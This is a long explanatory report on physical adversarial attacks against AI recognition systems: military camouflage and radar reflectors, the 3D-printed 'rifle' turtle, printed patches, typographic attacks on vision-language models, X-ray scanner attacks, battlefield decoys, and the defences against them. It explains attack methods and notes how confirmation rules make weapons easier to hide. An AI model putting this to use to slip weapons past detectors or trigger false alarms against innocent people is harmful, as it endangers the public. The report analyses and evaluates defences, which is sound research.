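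This is because a pattern has finer detail than the vehicle it is meant to hide. With the camera from the earlier example, a Jeep 4.2 m long spans about 230 pixels from 100 feet and 57 from 400 feet, which is still enough to recognise it as a vehicle. Over the same range, a pattern 1 m wide shrinks from 55 pixels to 14 and loses most of its detail. Zhang and colleagues estimate that at realistic surveillance distances, a pattern would have to be at least the size of a football field.

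Video makes hiding harder still. At 30 frames per second, even a pattern that fooled the detector in 99% of frames would let it find the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. In practice, the vehicle could stay hidden for longer stretches because neighbouring frames are similar.

In the simulated radar test, adding a reflector to each vehicle lowered the detector's mAP from 57 to 32, while scattering reflectors at random over the scene had no effect. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors on the vehicles brought its mAP back to 56. The researchers also note that bright spots attract attention and might lead the enemy to send a camera to the area. A force that can transmit false radar echoes has no reason to target only the software, since false echoes can fool human analysts too.

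The voice test is the only one that directly compares an optimised attack with crude methods. Software that identifies speakers was right 82% of the time on unaltered recordings. Its accuracy fell to 70% with the optimised attack, 56% with added static and 32% with a lower sampling rate. The comparison is unfair to the optimised attack, though, because it was designed to fool transcription software rather than speaker identification software.

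The report also argues that a pattern on a vehicle's roof doesn't fool radar, so an attacker has to deceive several sensors at once. Zhang and colleagues warn that sensors can fail together. In 2018, an Uber test car with a camera, radar and laser sensors killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software reclassified her at least six times, each time discarding the record of her movement.

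### How the argument has held up

The claim that attackers lack the necessary knowledge is the weakest part of the argument, even on RAND's own evidence. In a digital test on small everyday photographs, a white-box attack lowered a classifier's accuracy from 73% to 8%. An attacker who knew neither the network's design nor its training data still lowered it to 18%. The successful transfer from AConvNet to AlexNet also suggests that an attack can work without knowledge of the target network, and SAIPAS removes the need to know the viewing angle. None of these tests involved a real military system, but they give little reason to rely on keeping a system's details secret.

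The argument about distance has held up better. SAIPAS does not contradict it, because radar reflectors, unlike printed patterns, stay bright from far away. Small attack drones do not contradict it either, although they fly right up to their targets. A drone at 100 knots covers the last 100 feet in 0.6 seconds and would normally have found its target well before that. A drone that searches from very low altitude would be more exposed to deception.

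Whether defenders can quickly repair their software depends on the organisation using it. Zhang and colleagues say that updating the model is often trivial once someone discovers an attack, and that a software update takes a matter of hours. But in *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), the transcript of a panel at the Washington think tank CSIS, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, described the problem of a model that gets an update perhaps twice a year while the enemy starts covering things with tarpaulins or using different vehicles. If the fix takes six months, she said, the enemy can put something else on top the next day.

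Slow updates help both optimised attacks and tarpaulins, so Moore's point is no reason to prefer optimised attacks. But it does make the radar detector's recovery to 56 after retraining less reassuring. The detector recovered against a kind of reflector placement the researchers already knew about, and an enemy can change the placement.

*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) agrees with RAND that academic attacks may fail in real situations. It adds that, for someone with access to the computers, an ordinary cyber attack on the AI system would often be more practical than a mathematical one.

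### Tyres on bombers

The best-known recent use of ordinary camouflage against recognition software is probably the tyres Russia laid on its bombers. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) describes satellite images from 2023 showing tyres on the wings and fuselages of Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at Engels-2, an air base that Ukrainian drones had attacked repeatedly. Around the same time, reports emerged that Ukraine was using a version of its Neptune missile with an infrared imaging seeker. Such a seeker compares its infrared image with stored images of targets and doesn't rely on radio signals an enemy could jam.

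Tyres could interfere with that comparison because they break up the wing's smooth outline and colour in an ordinary picture, and may also change the pattern of warm and cool surfaces that an infrared seeker records. Some observers thought the tyres were instead meant as physical protection against drones, but the tyres could serve both purposes.

At the 2024 panel, Moore said that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising a plane from above when there are tyres on its wings, which she called a "classic unclassified example". She mentioned neither Russia nor missiles in that passage. The War Zone made the natural connection to the bombers and presented her remarks as official confirmation that the aim was to confuse missiles.

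Moore gave no figures to show whether the tyres saved any aircraft, and an earlier article, The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires to Protect Its Bombers From Attack*, says that their effectiveness is unknown and depends on the weapon. A seeker that compares the whole outline of a plane might be less affected by tyres than a network that relies on local detail. A missile aimed at a parking space by satellite navigation would not be affected.

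Even so, the case fits RAND's argument well. Tyres are cheap, the ground crew needs no access to the missile's software, and nobody has to calculate a pattern. A parked bomber also suits any kind of cover better than a tank on the road does, because it isn't moving.

### DARPA's programmes

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has run two programmes on deceiving AI. The earlier, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), released open-source tools that let researchers test models and defences against known attacks. These make laboratory results easier to compare, but they don't show what happens to a vehicle in the field.

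Most demonstrations of attacks on AI have taken place in laboratories, where researchers control the data and can see inside the model, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025). DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness* reports that nobody has practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, so the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". The later programme of the same name (SABER) is meant to assess those risks.

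RAND treats the lack of practical attacks as a sign that they are hard to carry out, while DARPA, working from much the same evidence, attributes it to a lack of testing. An experiment and a clear physical reason support RAND's view for printed patterns seen from high altitude. Neither organization has a field test for radar, so DARPA's caution seems better justified there. SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told DARPA that no well-developed capability exists for assessing AI systems already in use on the battlefield.

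SABER is building a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program* says that it will assess autonomous ground and air systems that could enter service within one to three years. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) names two test systems, a ground vehicle with colour cameras and laser sensors and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. The red team must consider effects on several sensors, and it will receive different amounts of information about the systems so DARPA can measure how much an attacker's knowledge matters. It may combine physical objects with cyber attacks. Neither test system carries a synthetic aperture radar, so the tests described there would not show whether reflectors like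 those in SAIPAS work outside a simulation. No results from SABER appear to be public yet.

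## Making harmless objects register as weapons

An army that can't hide its launchers can set out copies to trigger false alarms in the enemy's recognition software. This is a separate problem from making the software miss a real launcher.

An attacker who wants to hide a weapon can accept almost any mistake, because a pistol that the software labels as an umbrella, or doesn't detect at all, raises no alarm. Causing a false alarm requires a weapon label. Five of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are kinds of turtle, so someone who only wants a classifier to mislabel a turtle can accept any of the other 995, but just a few of those are firearms. In *CAAP* (2026), a study of printed patterns that fool palmprint recognition, forcing one chosen identity was harder than causing any error at all, though it sometimes worked. The difference in difficulty should be smaller for a detector whose only class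 is "gun", because every false alarm it raises has the label the attacker wants.

In other respects, causing a false alarm is easier than hiding a weapon. Someone hiding a gun from a camera has to go undetected in every frame, while a single misclassified frame may be enough to cause a false alarm. Lowering the detector's threshold makes weapons harder to hide but also makes it easier for a harmless object to pass as one.

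The harm from a false alarm also falls on different people than the harm from a hidden weapon. A person who hides a weapon is trying to avoid attention, whereas a false alarm directs attention, and perhaps force, at someone near the object who may know nothing about it.

Detection software can mistake a harmless object for a weapon because the object looks like one, as a replica pistol does. It can also give a high score to an object that looks harmless to people, usually because someone has optimised the object's surface to produce that score. A person reviewing the alarm would probably reject the optimised object but could easily accept the replica.

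### The turtle and the rifle

The best-known object optimised to fool a classifier is a 3D-printed turtle. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) coloured its shell and skin so that a standard image classifier labelled it a rifle from most viewpoints. Earlier altered images had often stopped fooling classifiers when the camera moved or the light changed, and some researchers had concluded that real systems faced little risk.

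The team's method, expectation over transformations, includes those changes in the calculation. Instead of looking for a colouring that works in one picture, a computer looks for one that works on average over many simulated pictures:

choose x′ to maximise E[log P(y | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

In this formula, x is the turtle's original colouring and x′ the altered one. Each t is one way of photographing the turtle, with its own angle, distance, lighting and camera noise, and E is the average over all of them. P(y | t(x′)) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the chosen label y, here "rifle". The function d measures how different the two colourings look in the photograph, and λ sets how heavily that difference counts against the result. The formula is much like the general one for hiding an object, except that the computer raises the score of a chosen label instead of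 lowering the score of the true one.

Because of the logarithm, colourings that work from every viewpoint score higher. Suppose one colouring gives "rifle" a probability of 0.99 from three viewpoints and 0.01 from a fourth, while another gives it 0.6 from all four. The average logarithms are −1.16 and −0.51, so the second colouring, which makes "rifle" the top label from every viewpoint, scores higher.

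The computer searches in small steps, as it does for hiding an object, using 40 simulated pictures at each step. Each pixel is a weighted sum of colours on the turtle's surface, plus a constant, so the computer can calculate how changing any of those colours would affect the classifier's output. The team also simulated printing errors because the 3D printer did not reproduce colours accurately.

Athalye and colleagues printed two objects, chose a false label for each at random, and took 100 photographs of each while walking around it and moving it up and down. They used the Inception-v3 classifier, which labelled 78% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly.

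| Object | Chosen label | Given the chosen label | Given another wrong label | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | rifle | 82 | 16 | 2 |
| Baseball | espresso | 59 | 31 | 10 |

The classifier labelled ordinary prints of the same objects correctly every time. The turtle also registered as a weapon more often than the 82% figure suggests. After "rifle", its most common labels were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", so some of the 16 other errors would have raised a weapon alarm too.

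The result does not seem to be specific to the turtle. In simulation, the team paired each of ten objects with 20 random labels, and the success rate across the 200 pairs averaged 83.4%, although it varied widely. But this was a white-box test against one classifier, and the simulated camera stayed within a narrow range of distances. The classifier also only labelled the object, whereas a weapon detector must also find it in a wider scene.

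The attack also depends on the image coming from an ordinary camera. The team changed only the turtle's colours, so a baggage scanner would still record a solid turtle.

### Printed patterns in real places

A larger test used detectors and less controlled photographs. For *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) printed 60 patches, each optimised to make one of three detectors report an object that wasn't there. The ten target objects included apples, suitcases and people, but no weapons. Twenty volunteers took 1,011 pictures of the patches in public places with their phones, from whatever distance and angle they liked. The table shows how often a detector reported the target object at the patch with a confidence above 0.3.

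| Patch optimised against | Detector tested | Patch inserted digitally | Printed patch photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% |
| RetinaNet | RetinaNet | 39% | 3% |
| SSD | SSD | 23% | 6% |
| Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet | 37% | 5% |
| SSD | Faster R-CNN | 8% | 14% |

Printing and photographing the patches removed most of the effect. The first row's figure rose from 17% to 43% if any reported object counted. Round patches often registered as doughnuts and square ones as kites, so both the outline and the pattern affected the result.

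Patch size probably explains much of the difference from the turtle. A typical patch filled about 2% of the picture. In the 11 photographs where a patch made for Faster R-CNN filled at least 10% of the picture, that detector reported the chosen object every time. This is a small sample, but the result is consistent with the tests on a Jeep, where printed patterns lost their effect as the drone climbed.

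A success rate of 17% may still be a problem on video. If each frame had a 17% chance of a false detection, the chance of at least one in ten independent frames would be 84%. The figure for real footage would be lower, especially if the system requires several detections in a row.

An object can cause a false detection even if the picture on it looks natural. *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models* (2020) describes a way to generate such pictures, including a logo that a traffic-sign detector labelled as a danger sign. The false detections persisted when the researchers moved the camera.

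No one appears to have published a test of an object optimised to register as a gun on a weapon detector. Such optimisation may be unnecessary for X-ray machines, since the plain metal brackets that Gaus and colleagues scanned caused many false alarms.

### Whether current models are still open to this

The original turtle would probably not fool a current model. Its makers optimised it against a single classifier from 2015, and Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World*, list it among the objects whose effect does not carry over to other models. Their method starts from a few photographs of an object, then changes its colours and slightly alters its shape. They report that several classifiers not used in the optimisation give the resulting objects the chosen label, and that 3D-printed versions also work.

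Newer architectures have not removed the weakness. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), an optimised covering on a 1:18 scale model succeeded in 73% of physical tests against convolutional networks and 71% against vision transformers. The covering was camouflage, so it did not have to make the networks assign a particular label.

Vision-language models, which generate text answers to questions about images, are a more recent alternative to detectors. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) optimised patches to hide people from five small vision-language models and six detectors. Excluding failures that a plain grey patch also caused, the failure rates were 9% to 58% for the vision-language models and 18% to 78% for the detectors. On street scenes, many of the failures were misplaced boxes rather than missing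 ones. Optimised patterns therefore still affect these vision-language models, but the team inserted the patches digitally and had full access to every model.

Models that read also allow a much cruder method. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, photographed objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". They then asked each model to choose between the object and the word. The results for four models were:

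| Model | Correct, word covered | Correct, word visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (an OpenAI version from 2021) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The 34-billion-parameter version of LLaVA uses the same image network as the smaller one but got 84.9% right with the word visible. A larger language model can evidently make up for some of the image network's weakness. The question made the attack easier, though, because it offered the written word as one of only two answers. A system that simply asks what is in the picture might make fewer such errors.

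GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are no longer the strongest models, and nobody appears to have repeated the turtle experiment on stronger ones. *V-Attack* (2025) includes an altered picture of a dog that OpenAI's o3 labelled as a cat after 12 seconds of reasoning, but that is one digital image. An attacker who can run a model on their own computer could probably still make an object that the model mislabels in a chosen way. It is much less certain that this would work on a large commercial model that the attacker can only query.

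### Decoys in the war in Ukraine

Military decoys mostly work by resembling real weapons, which requires no access to the enemy's software. In August 2022 the Washington Post reported that Ukraine was using wooden copies of American rocket launchers, including the truck-mounted HIMARS. According to the article, Russian drones filmed the copies and sent their positions to ships in the Black Sea that carry Kalibr cruise missiles. A senior Ukrainian official said the copies had drawn at least ten of these missiles within a few weeks.

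The figure comes from one unnamed official on the side that benefits from it. The newspaper saw photographs of the copies but did not count the missiles itself. A US diplomat said Russia had claimed to have hit more HIMARS than the United States had sent, a number the Pentagon put at 16. Strikes on decoys would explain that claim, but so would exaggeration. The article doesn't mention recognition software, so the copies may have deceived only the people watching the drone footage.

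To tell good copies from real launchers, Russia would have needed another sensor or would have had to watch which ones fired. Better software would not necessarily have helped, just as it cannot tell toy pistols from real ones that look the same on camera.

Some decoy makers now claim to deceive other sensors too. El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables "low cost"* (2026), which relays an investigation by The Telegraph, describes Russia's use of inflatable Chinese copies of fighter jets, tanks and air-defence systems. Some of the inflatable aircraft cost only a few hundred dollars. The makers say certain models reproduce the heat and radio emissions of the real equipment, but the article gives no test results to support these sales claims.

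The scale of the trade is also uncertain. UA.News' *Rosja zakupiła w Chinach nadmuchiwane makiety sprzętu wojskowego za 120 mln dolarów* puts Russia's purchases of inflatable decoys at $120 million in its headline. According to the article, that figure covers all goods imported under a customs code that decoy makers use, so it may include other products.

In the case closest to deceiving a weapon detector, Russian troops have parked pickup trucks carrying uniformed mannequins and mock machine guns beside roads in occupied territory, according to UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories*. The trucks imitate the mobile teams that shoot at drones. Russian military bloggers say Ukraine is using drones that can identify targets by machine vision, and the mannequins are probably meant to deceive these drones. UNN says there is no reliable information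 on whether the mannequins work.

Russia and Ukraine both fly decoy drones alongside armed ones. In УНИАН's *Дальнобойные атаки ВСУ стали успешней*, the Ukrainian analyst Alexander Kovalenko says, without giving counts, that Russian crews usually fire anti-aircraft missiles at Ukrainian decoys that cost far less than the missiles. Dagens' *Russia faces a new challenge as Ukraine reveals clever strategy* describes jet-powered Ukrainian decoys that look like cruise or ballistic missiles on radar, though its account is third-hand, from a television interview with a Ukrainian commander.

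### What someone gains from a false alarm

The best-documented aim of decoys is to make the opponent waste weapons. Several reports describe this, and there is at least a rough figure for the wooden launchers. A decoy can be worth its cost even if nobody fires at it, because the enemy must spend time checking whether it is real. It can also gather information. ABC News' *Operation False Target* describes a Russian decoy drone with a live camera that locates Ukrainian air defences before it crashes or is shot down.

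Another aim is to cause so many false alarms that a detector's operators stop responding properly. Suppose a camera system raises ten false alarms for every correct one, so about 9% of its alarms are correct. If someone causes another 90 false alarms for every correct one, the share falls to about 1%. Operators may then check each alarm less carefully or raise the detector's alarm threshold, either of which makes it easier to bring in a real weapon.

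The war provides evidence for part of this. Kovalenko says the number of decoys overloads Russian crews, who have limited means of identifying targets by sight. Russia has also put dummy air-to-air missiles on attack drones, according to *Russians mount missile decoys on Shahed drones to mislead Ukraine’s air defense*. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, expects many interceptor teams to try to destroy the same drone because it looks important. These accounts describe crews that respond too much, but don't show that crews began to ignore alarms. No one seems to have documented anyone deliberately flooding a weapon detector at a school or checkpoint with false alarms.

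The most serious aim is to have force used against a chosen victim by making a detector register that person, or something near them, as a weapon. This still appears to be hypothetical. Braunegg and colleagues imagine a related case, in which a self-driving vehicle brakes or swerves because it registers a patch on the road as a car. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on such vehicles, treats making an object appear and making one disappear as separate goals. Neither work reports an attack on a real victim.

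Each step of a deliberate false alarm is plausible. Researchers have made harmless objects register as rifles, and police have pointed guns at a boy after a detector mistook his bag of chips for a weapon. But there is no known case in which someone caused such an alarm on purpose. One might be hard to recognise, because investigators would find the same things as after an accidental false alarm: an innocent person, a harmless object and a detector that had made a mistake.

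## Defences and how much accuracy they recover

Retraining a detector may make it harder to fool. Developers can also add separate software that looks for signs of an attack, or get further evidence from a second sensor or a longer stretch of video. Nearly all published tests measure how well these defences protect against attempts to hide something.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training adds attacked images, with correct labels, to the training data. In the form given in *PBCAT*, a computer solves one problem inside another:

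choose θ to minimise E[max L(f(x + δ), y)], with the maximum taken over every δ in B

Here θ stands for the numbers inside the network f, x is a training image, and y is its correct labels. δ is a change to the image, B is the set of changes the attacker may make, and L is the loss. The inner step searches for the permitted change that causes the largest loss. The outer step adjusts θ to reduce that loss, averaged over the training images.

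Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on unaltered images. Suppose network 1 has a loss of 0.1 on unaltered images and 3.0 under the worst permitted change, while network 2 has losses of 0.3 and 0.8. Ordinary training would lead to network 1, but adversarial training would lead to network 2, even though it makes more mistakes when there is no attack.

The protection also depends on B, the set of changes the attacker is allowed to make. Most research lets the attacker change every pixel slightly, for example by 4 steps out of 255. A printed patch or a piece of metal in a bag changes a few pixels by a large amount, so it lies outside that set.

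Researchers first developed adversarial training for classifiers, which only label an image. *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (2019) extended it to detectors, where training has to balance errors in labels against errors in location. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023) reports that starting with an adversarially trained backbone, the part of the network that computes features, made detectors much more robust than earlier methods had, with no change to their structure.

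### What retraining recovered in X-ray images

Liu and colleagues tested two kinds of retraining against their X-ray attack, which uses optimised metal objects. The first took less computation because it didn't require running the attack. They pasted one to four plain blue or orange patches into training images, to imitate stray pieces of metal or organic material, and mixed these images with an equal number of ordinary ones. The second was adversarial training on objects made by the attack, with different objects used for training and testing.

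| Detector and training | mAP, no attack | mAP, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| DOAM, ordinary images | 74.1 | 23.1 |
| DOAM, with added patches | 73.9 | 46.7 |
| SSD, ordinary images | 72.2 | 19.2 |
| SSD, trained on the attack | 73.5 | 53.5 |

The patches recovered 46% of the lost accuracy, and training on the attack recovered 65%. Neither noticeably reduced accuracy on ordinary images. The two results come from different detectors, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of which method is better.

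Training on ordinary pixel attacks did little to protect the detector against the metal objects. When they were in the bag, the AP of an SSD trained this way fell from 77 to 20 for folding knives and from 87 to 5 for multi-tool knives. Training on the metal objects themselves kept the AP under attack at 56 for folding knives and 58 for multi-tool knives. Both detectors used RobustDet, a training method that also changes the network so that it can treat attacked and ordinary images differently. The difference in results must therefore come mainly from the attacks used in training.

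In tests with real objects in a real scanner, the patches raised DOAM's mAP under attack from 33.2 to 51.2, recovering 31% of the accuracy lost to the attack. The detector trained on the attack scored 59.2, but its AP was 89 for scissors and only 18 for utility knives, so someone choosing which to carry would choose a utility knife.

These figures probably overstate how well the defences work. Liu and colleagues do not report recomputing the objects against the retrained detectors, as an attacker who knew about the retraining would. They also tested the defences only against the version of the attack that causes wrong labels, not the more dangerous version that makes the detector treat a blade as background.

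### Mixed attacks and transformer detectors

Comparing defences is difficult because researchers use different images, detectors and measures of success. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (2026), Winter, Martini and colleagues ran four attacks on seven detectors under the same conditions. All the attacks made digital changes across whole photographs of everyday scenes, so the results apply to weapon detectors only indirectly.

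The defence tests used a YOLOv3 detector retrained on attacked images. The two attacks were EBAD, which makes a detector mislabel objects, and OSFD, which disrupts both labels and locations. The table shows mean average precision (mAP) under the strongest version of EBAD.

| Images used in retraining | No attack | EBAD | OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.8 | 28.1 | 8.3 |
| EBAD | 68.7 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
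| OSFD | 73.5 | 53.5 | 69.1 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 64.8 | 68.9 |

Training on the mixture protected against both attacks almost as well as training on each one alone, but lost 2.8 points on ordinary photographs. Keeping many ordinary images in the training data did more harm than good. With a third attack, CAA, cutting the share of attacked images from 100% to 25% gained 2 points on ordinary photographs but lost 30 against OSFD.

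Here too the test seems to have been easier than a real attack. The detector retrained on OSFD scored 73.9 on images altered by a weak version of CAA, slightly more than its 73.5 on unaltered ones. That would be very odd if the alterations had been computed against the retrained detector, so Winter and colleagues probably reused images made to fool the original one.

The benchmark also shows how well an attack computed on one detector works on others. The next table gives the share of mAP that each detector lost to OSFD images made against YOLOv3.

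| Detector | Where it uses a transformer | mAP, no attack | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | nowhere | 75.8 | 91% |
| DETR | finding objects | 80.3 | 90% |
| Mask R-CNN | computing features | 86.9 | 86% |
| YOLOX | nowhere | 87.5 | 84% |
| DINO | both | 89.6 | 27% |

Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks transfer poorly to modern transformer detectors. That is true of DINO, but DETR and the transformer-based Mask R-CNN did about as badly as YOLOX, which has no transformer. DINO was also the most accurate detector on ordinary images, so its resistance may come partly from better training or a larger network.

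The benchmark included no attacks computed against DINO itself. DINO's largest loss, 40%, came from images made against Mask R-CNN, which computes its features with a smaller network of the same family. An attacker with a closer substitute might cause a larger loss. Switching to a detector like DINO could therefore hinder an attacker who has to guess what software a checkpoint runs, but the benchmark provides no evidence that it would stop one who has a copy of the detector.

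*PBCAT* trains detectors on attacks closer to those someone could carry out in front of a camera. It puts a small optimised patch on each object in the training images and adds faint noise across the whole picture. It places the patch at random within the object's outline box, because the network could learn to locate the box from a patch in a fixed position. It then keeps only the half of the patch that affects the loss most. Doubling the patch size made the detector less robust, perhaps because the larger patch destroys too much of the object for the network to learn from it.

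A Faster R-CNN trained this way had an AP of 60.2 and 56.4 for people wearing two kinds of clothing pattern designed to hide them. Neither pattern was used in training, and the attacks took the defence into account, so this is stronger evidence than the recoveries on X-ray images or in the benchmark. The training takes about as long as ordinary training because each calculation updates both the attack and the network. But the detector was still far from perfect, and the result may not carry over to pistols, which are much smaller targets than people.

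### Recognising the attack

A checkpoint could leave its detector unchanged and run a second classifier that only looks for signs of tampering. Liu and colleagues trained one on bags containing metal objects designed with an older attack method, then tested it on objects designed with their own method. Its accuracy was between 57% and 77%. They conclude in their conference slides that such classifiers "cannot reach high accuracy".

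Yet the same classifier had an AUC between 96.5% and 98.9%. AUC, the area under the curve that plots detections against false alarms, equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. It measures whether the scores are in the right order, whereas accuracy also depends on where the threshold is. Suppose the classifier gives these scores:

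- ordinary bags: 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10
- attacked bags: 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60

Every attacked bag scores higher than every ordinary one, so the AUC is 100%. With the usual threshold of 0.5, however, the classifier recognises only one of the four attacks, and its accuracy is 5 out of 8, or 62.5%. A threshold of 0.15 would classify all eight bags correctly.

The paper does not explain the gap, but the most likely cause is a badly placed threshold. If so, the classifier generalised better than its accuracy suggests, and a defender could correct the threshold without examples of the new attack. They could scan a few thousand ordinary bags and set the threshold just above nearly all of their scores.

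A detector with a high AUC might still not be good enough for a checkpoint. If 2% of ordinary bags score higher than every attacked bag and the other 98% score lower, the AUC is 98%, but any threshold that limits false alarms to 1% misses every attack. Since almost no bags contain an optimised object, a checkpoint would need a very low false alarm rate, and the AUC is a poor guide to performance at that rate.

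Other defences clean the image before it reaches the detector. Simple processing can ruin a pixel attack. In one test by Winter and colleagues, an attack reduced DETR's mAP to 13, but resizing the altered images to their original dimensions brought it back up to 67. Designers of physical attacks plan for such changes, so some defences find the patch and paint over it. One was trained on noisy-looking patches and, as Winter and colleagues note, works less well against natural-looking ones.

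### A second view or a different sensor

Adding another source of evidence helps only if it fails at different times. Suppose that each of two views of a bag misses 10% of weapons and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless bags, and that the errors are independent. The result depends on how the software combines the views:

| Rule | Weapons missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One view alone | 10% | 1% |
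| Alarm if either view finds a weapon | 1% | 2% |
| Alarm only if both views find a weapon | 19% | 0.01% |

The "either" rule makes weapons harder to hide, because the same arrangement of objects must keep the score below the threshold in both views. The "both" rule reduces false alarms, but someone hiding a weapon has to defeat only one view. No rule for combining two views can, by itself, both make weapons harder to hide and reduce false alarms.

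Shared causes of error weaken the gain. Suppose that in 4% of bags something hides the weapon from both views, such as a dense block of electronics, and that the remaining misses are independent. Each view still misses 10% overall. In the other 96% of bags, each view then misses 6.25% of weapons, so the share missed by both is

0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0625² = 0.044

That is 4.4%, more than four times the figure for independent errors. Improving the software for either view would barely lower the 4.4%, because the shared cause accounts for nine-tenths of it.

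The recent benchmark in *Can a Second-View Image Be a Language?* tests whether software can combine two X-ray views as an inspector does. It contains 45,613 pairs of top and side views, about half with overlapping objects, and includes questions about which object hides which and how far apart objects are in depth. The model built for it describes the top view, then the side view, then draws a conclusion. The paper reports improvements on all eight tasks, but the objects are things like phones, batteries, liquids and umbrellas, with no guns or knives, and nobody in the study was trying to deceive the software. The benchmark therefore shows only that the second view contains information a model can use.

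An attacker who knows about the second view can minimise the larger of the two views' scores, rather than the score from one view. This is harder but may be possible.

Computed tomography separates overlapping objects, so clutter should hide much less. An object optimised to fool the detector may still work, because the software that searches the three-dimensional image is usually still a neural network trained on examples. The attack by Liu and colleagues used flat images, so its success rate may not hold for tomography.

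Sensors that respond to different physical properties share fewer weaknesses than two views from the same machine. For example, a coat hides a pistol from a camera but not from a body scanner. But a single disguise can defeat several sensors if it changes something they all measure. Liu and colleagues review earlier attacks, including one that used an object neither a camera nor a lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) could detect. Both sensors record an object's shape, so altering the shape affects both. A metal replica of a pistol would likewise resemble a real one in images from a camera, an X-ray machine and a millimetre-wave scanner.

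Software can also give good sensors a shared weakness. If it uses a camera to choose where to point the other sensors, someone who hides from the camera also hides the weapon from the rest. The handgun detector that finds hands from a person's posture has the same weakness with only one camera, because it has to detect the posture first.

### Confirmation over successive frames

Video provides more evidence than a single image without requiring extra equipment. *MULTICAST* (Olmos, Pérez-Hernández and colleagues, 2021) describes a gun alarm with three stages. A Faster R-CNN detector searches each frame with a very low threshold of 0.1. A second detector, EfficientDet, then checks the area around each finding. If it confirms the gun in five consecutive frames, the system raises its highest alarm. From then on, a network that processes sequences predicts where the gun will be in the next frame,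 so the system can check there if the first detector loses it.

The researchers recorded ten short videos with home security cameras, five with a handgun and five without. A plain Faster R-CNN raised an alarm in all five gun videos and in four of the five others. The full system raised no false alarms but missed one of the guns. The paper's headline figure of an 80% reduction in false alarms comes from those four videos. The comparison also favoured the full system, because the plain detector raised an alarm after a detection in a single frame. Requiring detections in five consecutive frames might have removed some of the same false alarms.

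Results were more modest in five longer tests on YouTube videos, whose frames contained 4,713 visible guns in total. The system found 83% of them, up from 75%, and false detections fell from 648 to 457. In footage of a real jewellery robbery, false detections fell from 130 to 33, but the system found only 26 of 135 guns, up from 20.

Olmos and colleagues distinguish two kinds of false finding. Some flicker on and off from frame to frame. If such an error has an independent 5% chance of occurring in each frame, the chance of five in a row is about 1 in 3 million. Others persist because an object looks like a gun to the detector, as a glass and a mobile phone did in these videos, and waiting for more frames does not remove them. The second detector removed many of these persistent errors, presumably because a different network makes different mistakes, but a good replica should fool both detectors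 in every frame.

Nobody tested the system against deliberate deception, and for someone hiding a gun the rule of five frames could be a help. Take a pattern that makes the detector miss a gun in 90% of frames, and assume that the frames are independent. At 30 frames per second:

- if one finding is enough for an alarm, the alarm comes after about a third of a second on average
- if the software needs five findings in a row, it comes after about an hour

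Neither time is realistic for real video, but requiring confirmation clearly makes it harder to use a pattern that works only intermittently to cause a false alarm, and easier to use one to hide a weapon. A system could send single detections to a person and keep the five-frame rule for automatic alarms. *MULTICAST* has such an intermediate alarm level, which triggers human verification after one confirmed frame.

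### Guarantees against patches

The recovery figures so far come from testing defences against particular attacks. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack of a stated kind can succeed on a given image. Winter and colleagues describe several such defences. The earliest one for detectors covers changes spread over the whole image, as long as their total size stays below a limit. DetectorGuard covers patches meant to hide an object. It uses a separate, robustly trained classifier to check every part of the image for objects the detector may have missed.

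ObjectSeeker, a later method, masks parts of the image without needing to know what the patch looks like or where it is. Suppose the software makes 30 copies of a picture, each with a different area blanked out, so that any patch up to a certain size falls entirely inside at least one blanked area. If the detector finds the gun in all 30 copies of the unaltered picture, it will also find it in the copy where the patch is covered, because the two pictures are identical once that area is blanked out. Software that raises an alarm whenever the detector finds a gun in any copy therefore cannot miss this gun because of a patch up to that size.

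The guarantee depends on the number of patches as well as their size. Two patches in different places may require blanking two areas at once, which raises the number of combinations from 30 to 435. Four patches would raise it to 27,405. The X-ray attack normally used four metal objects, so a guarantee against a single small patch would not apply to it, even though the objects together covered only 1.78% of the image.

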